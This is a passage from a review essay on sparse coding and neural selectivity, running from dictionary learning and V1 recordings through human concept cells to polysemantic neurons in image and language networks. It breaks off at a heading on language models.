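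Learning made the activations sparser than inference alone did, raising their kurtosis from 7.0 with random atoms to 20 after training. Much of the initial sparseness came from the penalty, which pushes activity towards zero whether or not the atoms suit the data. Sparse activations are therefore weak evidence that the atoms correspond to anything in the images. The increase from training is better evidence because both measurements used the same penalty.

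### Why the data must have sparse causes

The objective yields selective units with a stable meaning only if the data have the right structure. Suppose that inputs in the plane have equal length and point in every direction equally often. Every input that does not lie along an atom then needs two of the three atoms, so each unit is active for two-thirds of the inputs. Turning all three atoms together by any angle leaves the average cost the same, so the objective favors no particular orientation. Now suppose that every input lies along one of three lines, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. With atoms on those lines, each input needs only one active unit, and each unit is active for a third of the inputs if the lines are equally common. Turning the atoms away from the lines raises the cost, so the penalty favors atoms that match the structure of the data.

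Olshausen and Field tested their algorithm on artificial images whose components they knew. One set was built from scattered single pixels, another from gratings (regular stripes across the whole patch) and a third from overlapping striped patches. Starting from random atoms, the algorithm recovered the components each time. The gratings are a useful control because they are not localized. The algorithm still learned them, so the localized atoms it learned from photographs reflect a property of photographs.

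In *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, David Field (1994) had already argued that photographs have this structure. He contrasted two ways to exploit regularities in images. A compact code, such as principal components, represents images with fewer cells. A sparse distributed code keeps the number of cells the same, and all cells are equally likely to respond across the full set of images, but each is unlikely to respond to any one image. Field proposed kurtosis as the signature of a sparse distributed code and measured it for 55 calibrated natural scenes. It was highest when the code's bandwidths matched those of cells in the visual cortex. Field chose his filters by hand, so this showed that cortical filters give sparse responses to natural scenes. Two years later, the learning algorithm showed that a search for sparseness leads to such filters.

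According to Field, the relevant structure is in the phase spectrum. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, each with an amplitude and a phase, which is the position of its peaks. At a sharp edge, waves of many frequencies line up. Correlations between pairs of pixels determine the amplitudes but contain no information about the phases, and principal components analysis uses only these correlations. The companion paper from 1996 illustrates this limitation with a picture of squiggly lines. Olshausen and Field recorded how often each combination of values occurred in pairs of pixels up to eight pixels apart, then generated a new picture with the same pairwise statistics, which contained no lines. When they used the statistics of 3-by-3-pixel blocks instead, the generated picture did contain lines.

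The structure of edges also makes a sparse code possible. An edge changes many pixels and contains waves of many frequencies, but an atom shaped like a short edge can represent it with one activation. Most patches contain few edges, so few atoms are active.

### Independent components

If images contain sparse causes, a different objective should also find them. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, looked for outputs that are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one output gives no information about the others. This is the strictest form of Barlow's goal of reducing redundancy. The method, independent component analysis (ICA), multiplies each patch by a matrix of filters, u = Wx, and adjusts W to maximize the joint entropy of the outputs after each has passed through an S-shaped function. Joint entropy measures how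 unpredictable the outputs are when taken together.

Independent component analysis (ICA) learned 144 filters from 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels, taken from four scenes with trees and leaves. Most of the filters were localized and oriented. Their outputs had a mean kurtosis of 10.04, against 3.74 for principal components and 4.5 for a filter that removes pairwise correlations while staying as local as possible. All three sets of outputs were uncorrelated, but the ICA outputs came closest to full independence.

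The agreement with Olshausen and Field is not fully independent, because Bell and Sejnowski acknowledged that their S-shaped function assumes sparsely distributed components. They noted that a version of ICA without this assumption would find a few components with the opposite kind of distribution, though most would still be sparse.

ICA also produces selective units, but without competition at inference. Each output is a single weighted sum, so its selectivity has to come entirely from the filter's direction. A filter ignores a cause only if it is perpendicular to that cause's direction. With two causes in a plane, each filter can be perpendicular to the cause it should ignore, as in the weighted sum that separates fur from feathers in a layer of two neurons. With three causes in the plane, this fails because no direction is perpendicular to two different lines. Only a nonlinear step, such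 as inference with a penalty, can then silence a unit for both of the other causes.

ICA in this form needs as many filters as there are pixels and has an exact inverse. According to Lewicki and Olshausen (1999), neither this form of ICA nor principal components analysis models noise separately from the signal or allows more atoms than input dimensions. Olshausen and Field's sparse coding method does both, but it does not force its activations to be independent, or even uncorrelated. Dictionary learning for neural networks uses sparse coding because superposition by definition involves more features than neurons.

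### Competition in a network

Olshausen and Field noted that their equations describe a network in which each filter weight is a connection and units with overlapping atoms are also connected. Christopher Rozell and colleagues later designed a network to compute sparse codes, the locally competitive algorithm. Each unit has an internal state that rises with its filter response and leaks away over time. The unit is active only when its state exceeds a threshold, and its output is the amount above the threshold. Each active unit inhibits the others in proportion to its output and the overlap between their atoms.

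In the three-atom example with a threshold of 0.3, the state of unit 2 rises fastest and crosses the threshold first. Unit 2 then inhibits units 1 and 3, whose states peak at about 0.28 and sink to 0.15, so they never become active. Unit 2 settles at an output of 0.7, below the true value of 1, because a penalty on absolute values shrinks the activations it does not remove. Applying the same threshold to the filter responses in one step, without inhibition, gives 0.2, 0.7 and 0.2, so units 1 and 3 stay active. *Convergence and Rate Analysis of Neural Networks for Sparse Approximation* (Balavoine, Romberg and Rozell, 2011) analyses whether and how fast the network converges, which earlier theory for neural networks did not cover.

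Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017), in *Sparse coding and autoencoders*, proved that one thresholded layer identifies the active atoms in a single step, with high probability, if few atoms are active, the atoms overlap little and the layer's weights are already close to the atoms. The encoder of a sparse autoencoder relies on this shortcut.

*The Interpretable Dictionary in Sparse Coding* (Kim, Onweller and colleagues, 2020) compared the competitive network with an autoencoder whose filters compute their responses in one pass. Both had 128 patterns of 16 by 16 pixels and learned from 1,000 information graphics, such as line graphs and bar charts. To represent one patch of a graph, the sparse coding network used 5 of its 128 units, while every filter in the autoencoder responded. This difference was expected, because a linear filter almost never outputs exactly zero. Two other results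 are more informative. After the weights were normalized, the average correlation between the responses of different units was 29.5 for sparse coding and 420.8 for the autoencoder. The autoencoder's filters for a red diagonal line and a blue one also responded almost identically across a graph, although their weights looked different, which shows that selective-looking weights do not guarantee selective responses. The corresponding sparse coding units responded only where their own line appeared.

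Whether neurons could carry out the learning is a separate problem. Willmore and colleagues object that Olshausen and Field's rule requires an error signal. The network would need a faithful copy of the stimulus to compare with its reconstruction, and it is hard to see where the copy would come from. They used a rule that needs no such signal, the Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro rule, which strengthens a neuron's connections when its response exceeds a moving threshold and weakens them when it falls below. It was the rule behind their 256 redundant neurons. Willmore and colleagues then divided each neuron's response by a term based on the summed squares of all the responses:

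c′ⱼ = βcⱼ / (α + Σ cᵢ²)

Real V1 neurons show a similar effect, called contrast normalization. With this effect, the model neurons came to prefer a much wider range of orientations, provided that α and β were of similar size. When α was much larger, the receptive fields were coarse and unoriented, and when α was much smaller, they were noise. A rule that acts on each neuron separately can therefore make neurons selective, but they must interact in some way to become selective for different things.

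*A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* (Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese, 2011) presents a more biologically realistic network, in which neurons send discrete impulses and each connection changes using only information available at that connection. After training on natural images, the network reproduced the full range of simple-cell receptive field shapes. This removes the strongest objection to the idea that the brain uses sparse coding, though it does not show that the brain does so.

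### Where the match with V1 fails

Bell and Sejnowski's filters mostly preferred very fine stripes, whereas cells in the cortex cover several octaves of spatial frequency. Roland Baddeley had argued that maximizing kurtosis was a poor goal, partly because it would produce filters two pixels wide. Bell and Sejnowski conceded that their results confirmed this to some extent. But when they ran their algorithm on Olshausen's filtered images, it produced localized patterns at several scales, much like those Olshausen and Field reported in 1996. Part of the match to the cortex therefore depends on how the experimenter prepares the images before learning.

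Some simple cells have nearly round fields with little preference for orientation, while others have several long stripes. The early models did not reproduce this range, possibly because they used the penalties described above, which increase with the strength of activity. A network that instead limits the number of active units, regardless of how strongly they respond, accurately predicts the distribution of field shapes in both cats and monkeys. This limit also avoids shrinkage, so unit 2 in the three-atom example would keep its full activation of 1.

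Experimental practice may have hidden some of the mismatch at first. Physiologists often use bars and gratings at various orientations to search for cells, and this method can easily miss cells with round fields. The early models were therefore compared with a sample biased towards neurons with oriented fields.

The model is a linear sum of still patterns, so it cannot account for some other properties. Olshausen and Field named direction selectivity, in which a cell responds to movement in one direction but not the opposite one, and the strongly nonlinear responses of complex cells and of neurons at later stages of visual processing.

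Sparse coding also predicts how receptive fields change when animals are reared with abnormal visual input. Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013), in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, applied three sparse coding models to six such conditions, and the models reproduced the observed changes in all six. This is a stronger test than matching ordinary receptive fields, because nobody designed the models to fit these cases. But all three did about equally well, so the results don't show which model is right.

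*Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation* (2016) describes networks of 50 and 1,000 neurons that inhibit one another as they learn, so they come to represent different features. The range of receptive field shapes depended mainly on the statistics of the input and very little on the exact nonlinear function in the learning rule. If many rules lead to the same fields, the resemblance of these fields to those in V1 is good evidence that natural images have sparse causes, but much weaker evidence that the cortex minimizes Olshausen and Field's objective function.

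## What recordings from brains show

If the cortex uses a sparse code, few of its neurons should be active at any moment, and each neuron should be active for few inputs. Physiologists have looked for both patterns in the sensory cortex of monkeys, rats, ferrets and mice. They have also recorded from people with epilepsy, whose doctors implant electrodes to find where the seizures start. Some of the neurons they found in these patients respond to very different pictures of one particular person.

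### Sparse activity in sensory cortex

In 2000, Vinje and Gallant recorded from V1 in awake monkeys and found that a neuron's responses became sparser when the image covered the area around its receptive field as well as the field itself. According to Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, larger stimuli also make the responses of different V1 neurons less correlated, possibly because the neurons inhibit one another. Units in a sparse coding model inhibit one another during inference, as in the three-atom example. A larger image activates more neurons, so more of them can inhibit their neighbours. The finding fits sparse coding, but inhibition that serves another purpose could also produce it.

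In the auditory cortex, a population's activity can be sparse even though its neurons are broadly tuned. Hromádka and colleagues recorded from 145 neurons in 24 awake rats that heard tones, sweeps in pitch, bursts of noise and natural sounds. They counted a neuron as firing strongly if its rate rose by more than 20 impulses a second, which amounts to one extra impulse in 50 milliseconds. Few neurons met this lenient standard, although single neurons often responded to a wide range of pitches. Half the neurons never responded, many others responded only briefly, and only about a quarter of the statistically significant responses exceeded the threshold. The seven most responsive neurons all fired narrow impulses, which are typical of inhibitory cells, so some of the busiest neurons may have been suppressing others.

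Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) measured population sparseness directly in monkey V1 in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer*. They used calcium imaging to record almost every neuron in a patch of layer 2, near the surface of the cortex, in two awake macaques, with 1,225 neurons in one and 982 in the other. Each monkey viewed 2,250 patches of natural scenes, three times each. A neuron counted as responding strongly if it exceeded half of its own highest response. On average, an image strongly activated 6.0 of the 1,225 neurons and 4.1 of the 982, or about 0.5 per cent. The average neuron responded strongly to 11 of the 2,250 images in one monkey and 9.3 in the other, also about 0.5 per cent. Many neurons had quite specific preferences. One responded most when the lower rim of a cat's eye fell on its receptive field, and tests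 with artificial patterns confirmed that it preferred that curve.

The two percentages agree because of how Tang and colleagues counted, although they present the agreement as a finding. Both figures come from one table in which each neuron either passes or fails its own threshold for each image. As Földiák's argument about on/off units implies, the average over rows must then equal the average over columns. The low value is informative, but it depends on the threshold, which is half of each neuron's highest response. The highest of 2,250 noisy responses is likely to be an overestimate, so fewer images pass. Calcium imaging also tends to make responses look sparser than electrodes do. Tang's group used an indicator whose signal they had found to be proportional to firing between 10 and 150 impulses a second, so their measurements of strong responses should be accurate, but those of weak responses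 are less certain.

Weak responses also carry information. Using the full population, a decoder identified which of the 2,250 images a monkey was viewing 54 per cent of the time in one animal and 38 per cent in the other, compared with 0.04 per cent for guessing. With only the strongest 0.5 per cent of responses and the rest set to zero, accuracy was 28 and 21 per cent. Removing only those strongest responses also cut accuracy by half. But to reach 99 per cent of its full accuracy, the decoder needed the strongest 40 per cent of responses in one monkey and 30 per cent in the other. The few strongest responses therefore carry far more than their share of the information, but a large part of it is spread across many weaker ones. Nobody knows how much of the information in the weaker responses the rest of the brain uses.

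### Does experience make the cortex sparser?

Low activity does not show that the cortex is optimized for it, because selective neurons would give sparse responses even if nothing in the brain rewarded sparseness. In *Sparse coding in striate and extrastriate visual cortex*, Willmore, Mazer and Gallant (2011) examine separately the assumptions that neural codes maximize sparseness and that sparse codes need few impulses.

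In 2009 Berkes, White and Fiser, in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, derived two predictions from a sparse coding model trained on photographs. The model's activity became sparser as it learned, so activity in a young animal's visual cortex should become sparser with experience. Weakening the connections through which the model's units compete made its activity less sparse. Anaesthesia disrupts connections within the cortex more than it disrupts the signal from the eyes, so it should make activity in the cortex less sparse.

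Both predictions failed. In 15 ferrets aged from about 29 days (eye opening) to 151 days, lifetime sparseness and two measures of population sparseness, recorded while the animals watched movie scenes, all fell with age, with correlations from −0.65 to −0.79. The activity of different recording sites also became more interdependent. In three rats, all three sparseness measures rose as the anaesthetic deepened.

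Each electrode in these multi-unit recordings picked up several cells at once, which hides some of the sparseness. Berkes and colleagues reply that they only compared conditions, so the absolute values do not matter. That holds if the electrodes picked up about the same number of cells, with about equally similar preferences, at every age. Anaesthesia also lowers background firing, which by itself raises S. But one of the three measures, the share of units below a threshold, does not depend on the background rate, and it rose too.

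Zylberberg and DeWeese responded to the ferret result with simulations. They used a 2011 spiking network by Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese, in which each neuron adjusts its threshold to reach a target firing rate. Activity became less sparse during training when the neurons began with high thresholds and strong mutual inhibition, and sparser when they began with lower thresholds and weaker inhibition. Both networks ended with similar sparseness and with receptive fields like those in V1. Activity in Olshausen and Field's original program could also become more or less sparse, depending on the size of its random starting atoms. If the atoms start small, a unit needs a large activation to contribute much, and the sparsity penalty turns most units off. As the atoms grow, more units become active.

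So a fall in sparseness during development does not refute sparse coding. However, neither a rise nor a fall supports a hypothesis that allows both. The anaesthesia experiment is a different test, which these simulations do not address. It is also a reason for caution about sparseness measured in anaesthetized animals, as in *Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons*, a calcium imaging study of mouse V1. Tang and colleagues recorded from awake monkeys, and Hromádka and colleagues from awake rats.

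### Broad responses and neurons with two preferences

Franco and colleagues found an average a of 0.77 for neurons in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex across 20 pictures, which means that a typical neuron fired to most of them. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) describe the responses there as graded, meaning that a neuron fires at different rates to different stimuli and these differences help to identify the stimulus. Such a neuron can carry a lot of information without having a meaning that can be stated in a few words.

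The most detailed evidence on broad responses comes from *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026). Karantzas, Franke and colleagues recorded 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4, an area midway along the visual pathway, using two macaques for each area and 7,500 to 15,000 natural images per session. They trained "digital twins", artificial networks that predict how each recorded neuron would respond to images the monkey never saw. They kept the 443 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons whose twins predicted new responses well, and computed each neuron's predicted response to 1.2 million images.

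Karantzas and colleagues measured the skewness of each neuron's responses, which is high when a few images produce much larger responses than the rest. The neurons formed a continuum from very sparse to broadly responsive. For convenience, they called a neuron non-sparse if its skewness was below 2, the value for an exponential distribution. By this definition, 315 of the 443 neurons in V1 (71 per cent) and 168 of the 205 in V4 (82 per cent) were non-sparse.

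Non-sparse neurons tended to fire steadily while the monkey looked at a grey screen, so their activity could go down as well as up. The images that suppressed a neuron most were about as similar to one another as the images that excited it most. A V4 neuron might be excited by one arrangement of curved contours and suppressed by another. Karantzas and colleagues placed each image on a map by its similarity to the neuron's most exciting and most suppressing images. Position on this map explained 23 per cent of the variation in the predicted responses of non-sparse V4 neurons and 13 per cent for sparse ones. With random images as the reference points, the figures fell to 4 and 2 per cent.

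A neuron with a raised baseline firing rate somewhat resembles a unit in Olshausen and Field's model, whose activation can be positive or negative. The neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, but its rate can fall below the baseline. Someone who looked only at the images that excite it most would give it a sensible label but miss its response to the images that suppress it.

The use of digital twins limits how widely the result applies. About half of the V4 neurons were excluded because their twins predicted their responses too poorly, though prediction quality had little to do with skewness. The images also had to be matched for contrast. In their preprint, Franke, Karantzas and colleagues (2025) stated that this ensured that responses reflected features and not contrast, but in the 2026 version they acknowledge that contrast may still explain some of the suppression.

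These results are not directly comparable with the 0.5 per cent of Tang and colleagues, although both teams recorded from macaque V1, because they used different measures. Tang's team imaged one layer and counted responses above half the maximum, while Karantzas's team recorded electrical impulses through the depth of the cortex and measured the whole spread of responses. The layer may also matter, since Hromádka and colleagues found significantly lower firing rates in layer 2 of rat auditory cortex than in the deeper layers.

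### Concept cells

The recorded neurons that most resemble Konorski's gnostic cells are in the human medial temporal lobe, a region on the inner side of the brain that includes the hippocampus and is needed for forming new memories. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight patients with epilepsy. In a morning session they showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, including some chosen after an interview with the patient. Later they showed three to eight different views of each person, landmark, animal or object that had produced a response.

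The recordings covered 993 units: 343 single cells and 650 multi-units. A unit counted as responding to a picture if its response exceeded the baseline by five standard deviations and included at least two impulses between 0.3 and 1 second after the picture appeared. By this criterion, 132 units responded to at least one picture, and these responded to an average of only 2.8 per cent of the pictures.

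Quian Quiroga and colleagues then tested whether units responded to a person or thing, or only to a particular picture. For each responsive unit, they measured how well its firing separated all the pictures of one person or thing from the other pictures, and compared the result with 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures. In 51 units, firing separated the real group better than any of the random ones. Of these units, 38 responded to a particular person, six to a landmark, five to an animal and two to a kind of food.

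In one patient, a unit in the hippocampus fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone and hardly at all for the other 80 pictures. A unit in another patient fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name, but not for pictures of other women dressed as Catwoman. In a third patient, a multi-unit responded to the Sydney Opera House, to the words "Sydney Opera" and to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. Photographs, drawings and printed names have almost no visual pattern in common, so these units must respond to something closer to the identity of the subject, or what the patient takes it to be. Researchers now call them concept cells.

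Only eight of the 132 responsive units fired for both a person and that person's written name, and for no other name. Eight of the 51 units that passed the invariance test responded to two people, or to a person and an object. Six of those eight were multi-units, so they may have mixed the signals of different cells.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues cautioned against concluding that each cell they found stands for only one thing. They pointed out that some cells responded to more than one person and that half an hour of recording covers a tiny part of what a patient could be shown. They also found it suspicious that the search succeeded so quickly, because an experimenter with a hundred pictures should almost never find a cell that responds to only one of the many thousands of things a person knows.

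### How many things activate one concept cell

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), turned that suspicion into an estimate. Their data came from 1,425 units in 34 sessions with 11 patients. Let a be the share of all the things a person knows that would activate a given cell. (For cells that either respond or do not, this is the same a as in the Rolls and Treves formula.) If the cell responds to s of the S pictures shown, and every value of a was equally likely beforehand, the probability density for a is

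f(a) = (S + 1) × C(S, s) × aˢ × (1 − a)^(S − s)

where C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose s pictures from S.

Suppose a cell responds to exactly one of 100 pictures. The chance of this is about 37 per cent if the cell responds to 1 per cent of all things, but about 0.5 per cent if it responds to one thing in 20,000, because the experimenter would have had to pick that thing by luck. The result is therefore about 74 times as likely with the less selective cell.

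One cell gives only a loose estimate of sparseness, and a cell that never responds gives a misleading one if considered alone. Waydo and colleagues therefore analysed all the units in a session together, including the silent ones, and averaged the resulting curves over the sessions. With the five-standard-deviation criterion, the averaged curve peaked at 0.23 per cent and had a mean of 0.54 per cent. With a looser criterion of three standard deviations, the peak was 0.70 per cent and the mean 1.2 per cent. They concluded that the sparseness, *a*, most likely lies between 0.2 and 1 per cent, far below the roughly 33 per cent that Rolls and Tovee had reported for a visual area in the monkey's temporal lobe.

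An adult recognizes perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 kinds of object, so a cell that responds to 0.54 per cent of them would respond to roughly 50 to 150. The medial temporal lobes contain about a billion neurons, so at the same rate a typical picture would activate about five million of them.

The same reasoning also works in reverse. The table shows the results expected from an average session, with 42 units and 88 pictures, if a person knows 20,000 things.

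| Things that activate each cell | Responsive units expected | Pictures expected to activate a unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 8.3 | 8.8 |
| 108 (0.54 per cent) | 15.9 | 17.9 |
| **Recorded average** | **7.9** | **16.4** |

If each cell responded to only one thing, most sessions would have found no responsive unit. No single row matches both recorded figures, because the number of responsive units fits about 50 things per cell and the number of effective pictures fits about 100. Waydo and colleagues assumed that all cells are equally selective, but this mismatch suggests that they are not. Some units responded to several pictures, and many responded to none. Collins and Jin (2006), in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, reached a related conclusion from the 2005 recordings. They calculated that grandmother cells could store information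 efficiently, but that cells with a distributed code would have to accompany them.

The estimate of a may be too high for two reasons. The pictures showed things familiar to the patient, which may activate more cells than unfamiliar things would, and the electrodes miss many cells that stay silent throughout. Waydo and colleagues therefore treat their figure as an upper bound. If some of the recorded cells have nothing to do with recognizing objects, they bias the estimate downward, but leaving out half of the unresponsive cells raised the mean only to 0.9 per cent.

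A more serious possibility is that the cells signal that something is recent or familiar, not what it is. The medial temporal lobe might then track only a few hundred things at a time, and a cell that responds to 0.5 per cent of them would respond to one or two. The estimate of a would still hold, but the figure of 50 to 150 things per cell would not.

### Bowers and the case for local codes

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers used findings like these to defend local codes in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009). Some psychological models of reading and recognition are "localist", with one unit for each known word or object. Others, known as parallel distributed processing (PDP) models, learn patterns of activity spread over many units. Bowers argued that single-neuron evidence is compatible with localist models because a cell that responds to several things may still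 represent only one of them. In a well-known localist model of reading, for example, the letters of "blur" partly activate the unit for "blue", which still represents only "blue". In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, he later stressed that the grandmother cell theory had always been only about familiar items, so it does not need a cell for every face a person might meet.

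Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), answered that a recording cannot show what a cell stands for in this sense. If the unit for "time" were removed from the reading model, the model could not recognize the word, because its knowledge of "time" lies in that unit's connections. Recordings measure activity, which can look much the same whether knowledge sits in one unit's connections or in those of many. Plaut and McClelland also questioned how much a selective response proves. In a monkey study that Bowers cited, one of 850 neurons responded strongly to only one of 27 faces. A localist would say that the other neurons stand for faces the experimenters did not show, but the selective neuron might have responded to some of those faces too.

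Bowers and his critics, Plaut and McClelland, also interpreted the estimate by Waydo and colleagues differently. Bowers suggested that the 50 to 150 things that activate a cell might all be versions of the same person. Plaut and McClelland replied that a is a share of distinct things. If each cell stood for just one, an a of at least 0.2 per cent would mean that a person knows at most 500 things, which is far too few. This objection is good if the medial temporal lobe represents everything a person knows, but weaker if the region keeps track of only a few hundred current items, which Waydo and colleagues left open as a possibility. In that case, the cells would come closer to a local code, but a temporary one with millions of cells for each item.

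Plaut and McClelland's deeper objection concerns what could count as the "one thing" a unit represents. A person's grandmother is one thing, but a person meets a particular piece of toast only once, so recognizing it must depend on a class, such as toast. Toast varies in its bread, browning and spread, and wherever the localist stops adding units, the code will lose some distinction that matters on some occasion. If every remembered piece of toast gets its own unit instead, many units contribute to recognizing the next one, and the code is no longer local. A distributed code handles this by giving similar things overlapping patterns.

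They also rejected the idea that PDP models are committed to dense codes. They proposed describing a code along two dimensions, the share of neurons that one thing activates and the degree to which a single neuron responds to unrelated things. A code can be very sparse even if each of its neurons responds to unrelated things. For instance, some neurons in the rat hippocampus fire in entirely different places in two very similar enclosures. The second dimension is close to what interpretability researchers mean by polysemanticity, and the measures of sparseness do not capture it.

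Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010) took a middle position in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*. They doubted that real recordings fit neatly into the categories of local, distributed and grandmother-cell coding. They treated these categories as regions of one continuum, better described by measuring sparseness, and thought that different brain areas may use different codes. *The Value of Failure in Science*, a history of the grandmother-cell idea, makes a different objection to Bowers, arguing that showing the idea is possible is not enough to justify reviving it.

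Larger recordings from patients have since made a strictly local code look less likely. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019) recorded 4,917 units in 25 patients who viewed 100 pictures, ten from each of ten categories (*Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*). A program trained to recognize a picture's category from the pattern of activity also succeeded on pictures it had not been trained on. If each cell responded to only one thing, the pattern for a new animal would have no active cells in common with the patterns for other animals, and the program would have had no basis for recognizing it as an animal. The shared activity could still come from localist cells that respond weakly to similar things, as a cell for the word "blue" does to "blur", so the result is stronger evidence against the strict version of the theory than against the one Bowers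 defends.

*Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (2025) analysed 721 neurons from 24 people. Its decoding model used a large share of the neurons to distinguish five categories of picture, though each neuron contributed only at particular moments. *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* (2025) tested for sparse coding of items that people had studied earlier. It found sparse coding only for items that people later remembered and that had raised a neuron's firing from low to high when first studied. Among the regions recorded, only the hippocampus showed this effect. Sparse coding there may depend on what happened during learning rather than be a fixed property of the cells.

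### What the recordings license

Highly selective cells are common in at least two parts of the brain, the upper layers of V1 and the medial temporal lobe. This supports the claim that biological networks can represent things sparsely, but it does not show that the cortex as a whole gives each concept its own selective unit. In inferotemporal cortex and V4, many neurons respond to most images, and in prefrontal cortex, many respond to combinations of several variables, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. Even a concept cell is a poor model of a unit with one meaning. If it responds to 100 things and the experimenters showed only one of them, the name they gave it covers a hundredth of what activates it.

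## Selective and mixed neurons in artificial networks

Researchers can present an artificial neuron with millions of inputs and record every response exactly, so in principle they can check whether a name like "Jennifer Aniston unit" describes everything that activates it. Most early studies looked only at the inputs that activated a neuron most strongly. On that evidence, some neurons had a clear meaning and others seemed to have several.

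### Object detectors in image networks

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, trained a network to name the kind of scene in a photograph, such as a bedroom, using labels that did not mention objects. To find which part of a picture a unit responded to, they covered one small patch at a time and noted where this changed the unit's activation. They then showed people the relevant parts of the 60 pictures that activated each unit most and asked what those parts had in common. In the later layers, many units responded to objects such as beds and lamps. A bed is good evidence of a bedroom, so a network trained only to name scenes can still learn to detect beds.

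Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the human judges with labelled data in *Network Dissection*. They gathered about 63,000 pictures in which people had marked where some 1,200 concepts appeared, including objects, parts, materials and colours. A unit in this kind of network applies the same weights at every position in a picture, so it produces a map of activations. Bau and colleagues kept the strongest 0.5 per cent of each unit's activations over all pictures and positions. They then compared this region, M, with the region L that people had marked for a concept:

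IoU = (area in both M and L) / (area in M or L or both)

A unit counted as a detector of a concept if this ratio exceeded 0.04. This threshold is low, since M and L need to overlap by only about 8 per cent when they are the same size. The activation cut-off also gives every unit the same activation density, so the score reflects what a unit's strongest responses have in common, not how selective the unit is.

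Bau and colleagues also tested whether neurons are special directions in a network's activation space. They took the 256 units in a late layer of AlexNet, trained on scenes, and rotated the space at random, so that each new unit was a weighted sum of the old ones. The rotation lost no information, because the next layer could undo it, but the number of different concepts detected by individual units fell by about 80 per cent. Rotation would have made little difference if the interpretable directions lay at random angles to the neurons. A likely reason the neurons' axes are special is that the network sets negative sums to zero separately for each neuron.

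Rotation can also produce mixed units without superposition. Suppose fur activates only neuron 1 and feathers activate only neuron 2. After a 45-degree rotation, each feature changes both new units, although there are still as many units as features. The research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes this and two other ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. The network can represent features nonlinearly, or it can represent inputs by composition, without separate features.

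### Neurons for sentiment and for people

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a language model with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews, solely to predict the next character. They then trained a simple classifier on the units' activations to separate positive from negative film reviews, and it relied heavily on one unit. With a threshold on that unit alone, they classified 92.3 per cent of the test reviews correctly, against 92.9 per cent with all 4,096 units. When they fixed the unit at a high or low value, the model wrote positive or negative reviews.

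The sentiment neuron is easy to interpret, but it is not selective as measured by lifetime sparseness. Nearly every review expresses an opinion, and the neuron's activations formed two clusters, one for praise and one for complaint. A neuron can therefore be interpretable without being sparse if it responds to a feature that is present in almost every input.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) reported neurons much closer to the concept cells of the medial temporal lobe. They studied CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, a picture of the word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. Similarly, the Halle Berry unit that Quian Quiroga and colleagues found in a patient responded to photographs, a drawing and her written name. CLIP's training may explain its neuron's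 responses, since photographs of spiders and pictures of the word both go with captions that mention spiders. Responding to writing also makes the model easy to mislead. When Goh and colleagues stuck a label reading "iPod" on an apple, the model classified the apple as an iPod.

Like their biological counterparts, these neurons don't respond exclusively to one subject. The neuron for Donald Trump also responded, more weakly, to close associates such as Mike Pence. A label like "Trump neuron" describes the strongest responses well but gives little information about the weaker ones.

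### Mixed neurons in image networks

Gale and colleagues examined how well such labels describe a unit's responses beyond the strongest ones. Besides the AlexNet unit for monarch butterflies, they tested a few units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that earlier researchers had described as object detectors. Like the monarch unit, these had poor hit rates or many false alarms. However, they scored units against whole-image labels, which penalizes units that detect parts of objects. A perfect wheel detector would have a poor hit rate for cars, because many photographs of cars show no wheels.

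Other researchers concluded that some neurons have no single meaning. The best-known example comes from InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which Google researchers introduced in 2014. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found that one of its neurons, 4e:55, responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They rejected the idea that the neuron was detecting a feature shared by cats and cars, because images generated to excite it showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with nothing obvious in common. They called such neurons polysemantic.

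Olah and colleagues also traced a possible cause of this mixing. An earlier layer contained a neuron that responded only to cars, built from detectors of windows, car bodies and wheels. In the next layer, the connections from this car neuron spread to several neurons that mainly responded to dogs. Since the network had already separated cars from everything else, the mixing did not look like a failure to tell cars and dogs apart. They suggested that the network could use fewer neurons by sharing them between cars and dogs, because a picture rarely shows both at close range, an idea known as superposition.

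The cat-and-car neuron became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, and AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* uses it to introduce the subject. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes polysemantic neurons as a roadblock for the original project, which needed neurons with clear meanings to trace how one layer computes the next.

### Mixed neurons in language models

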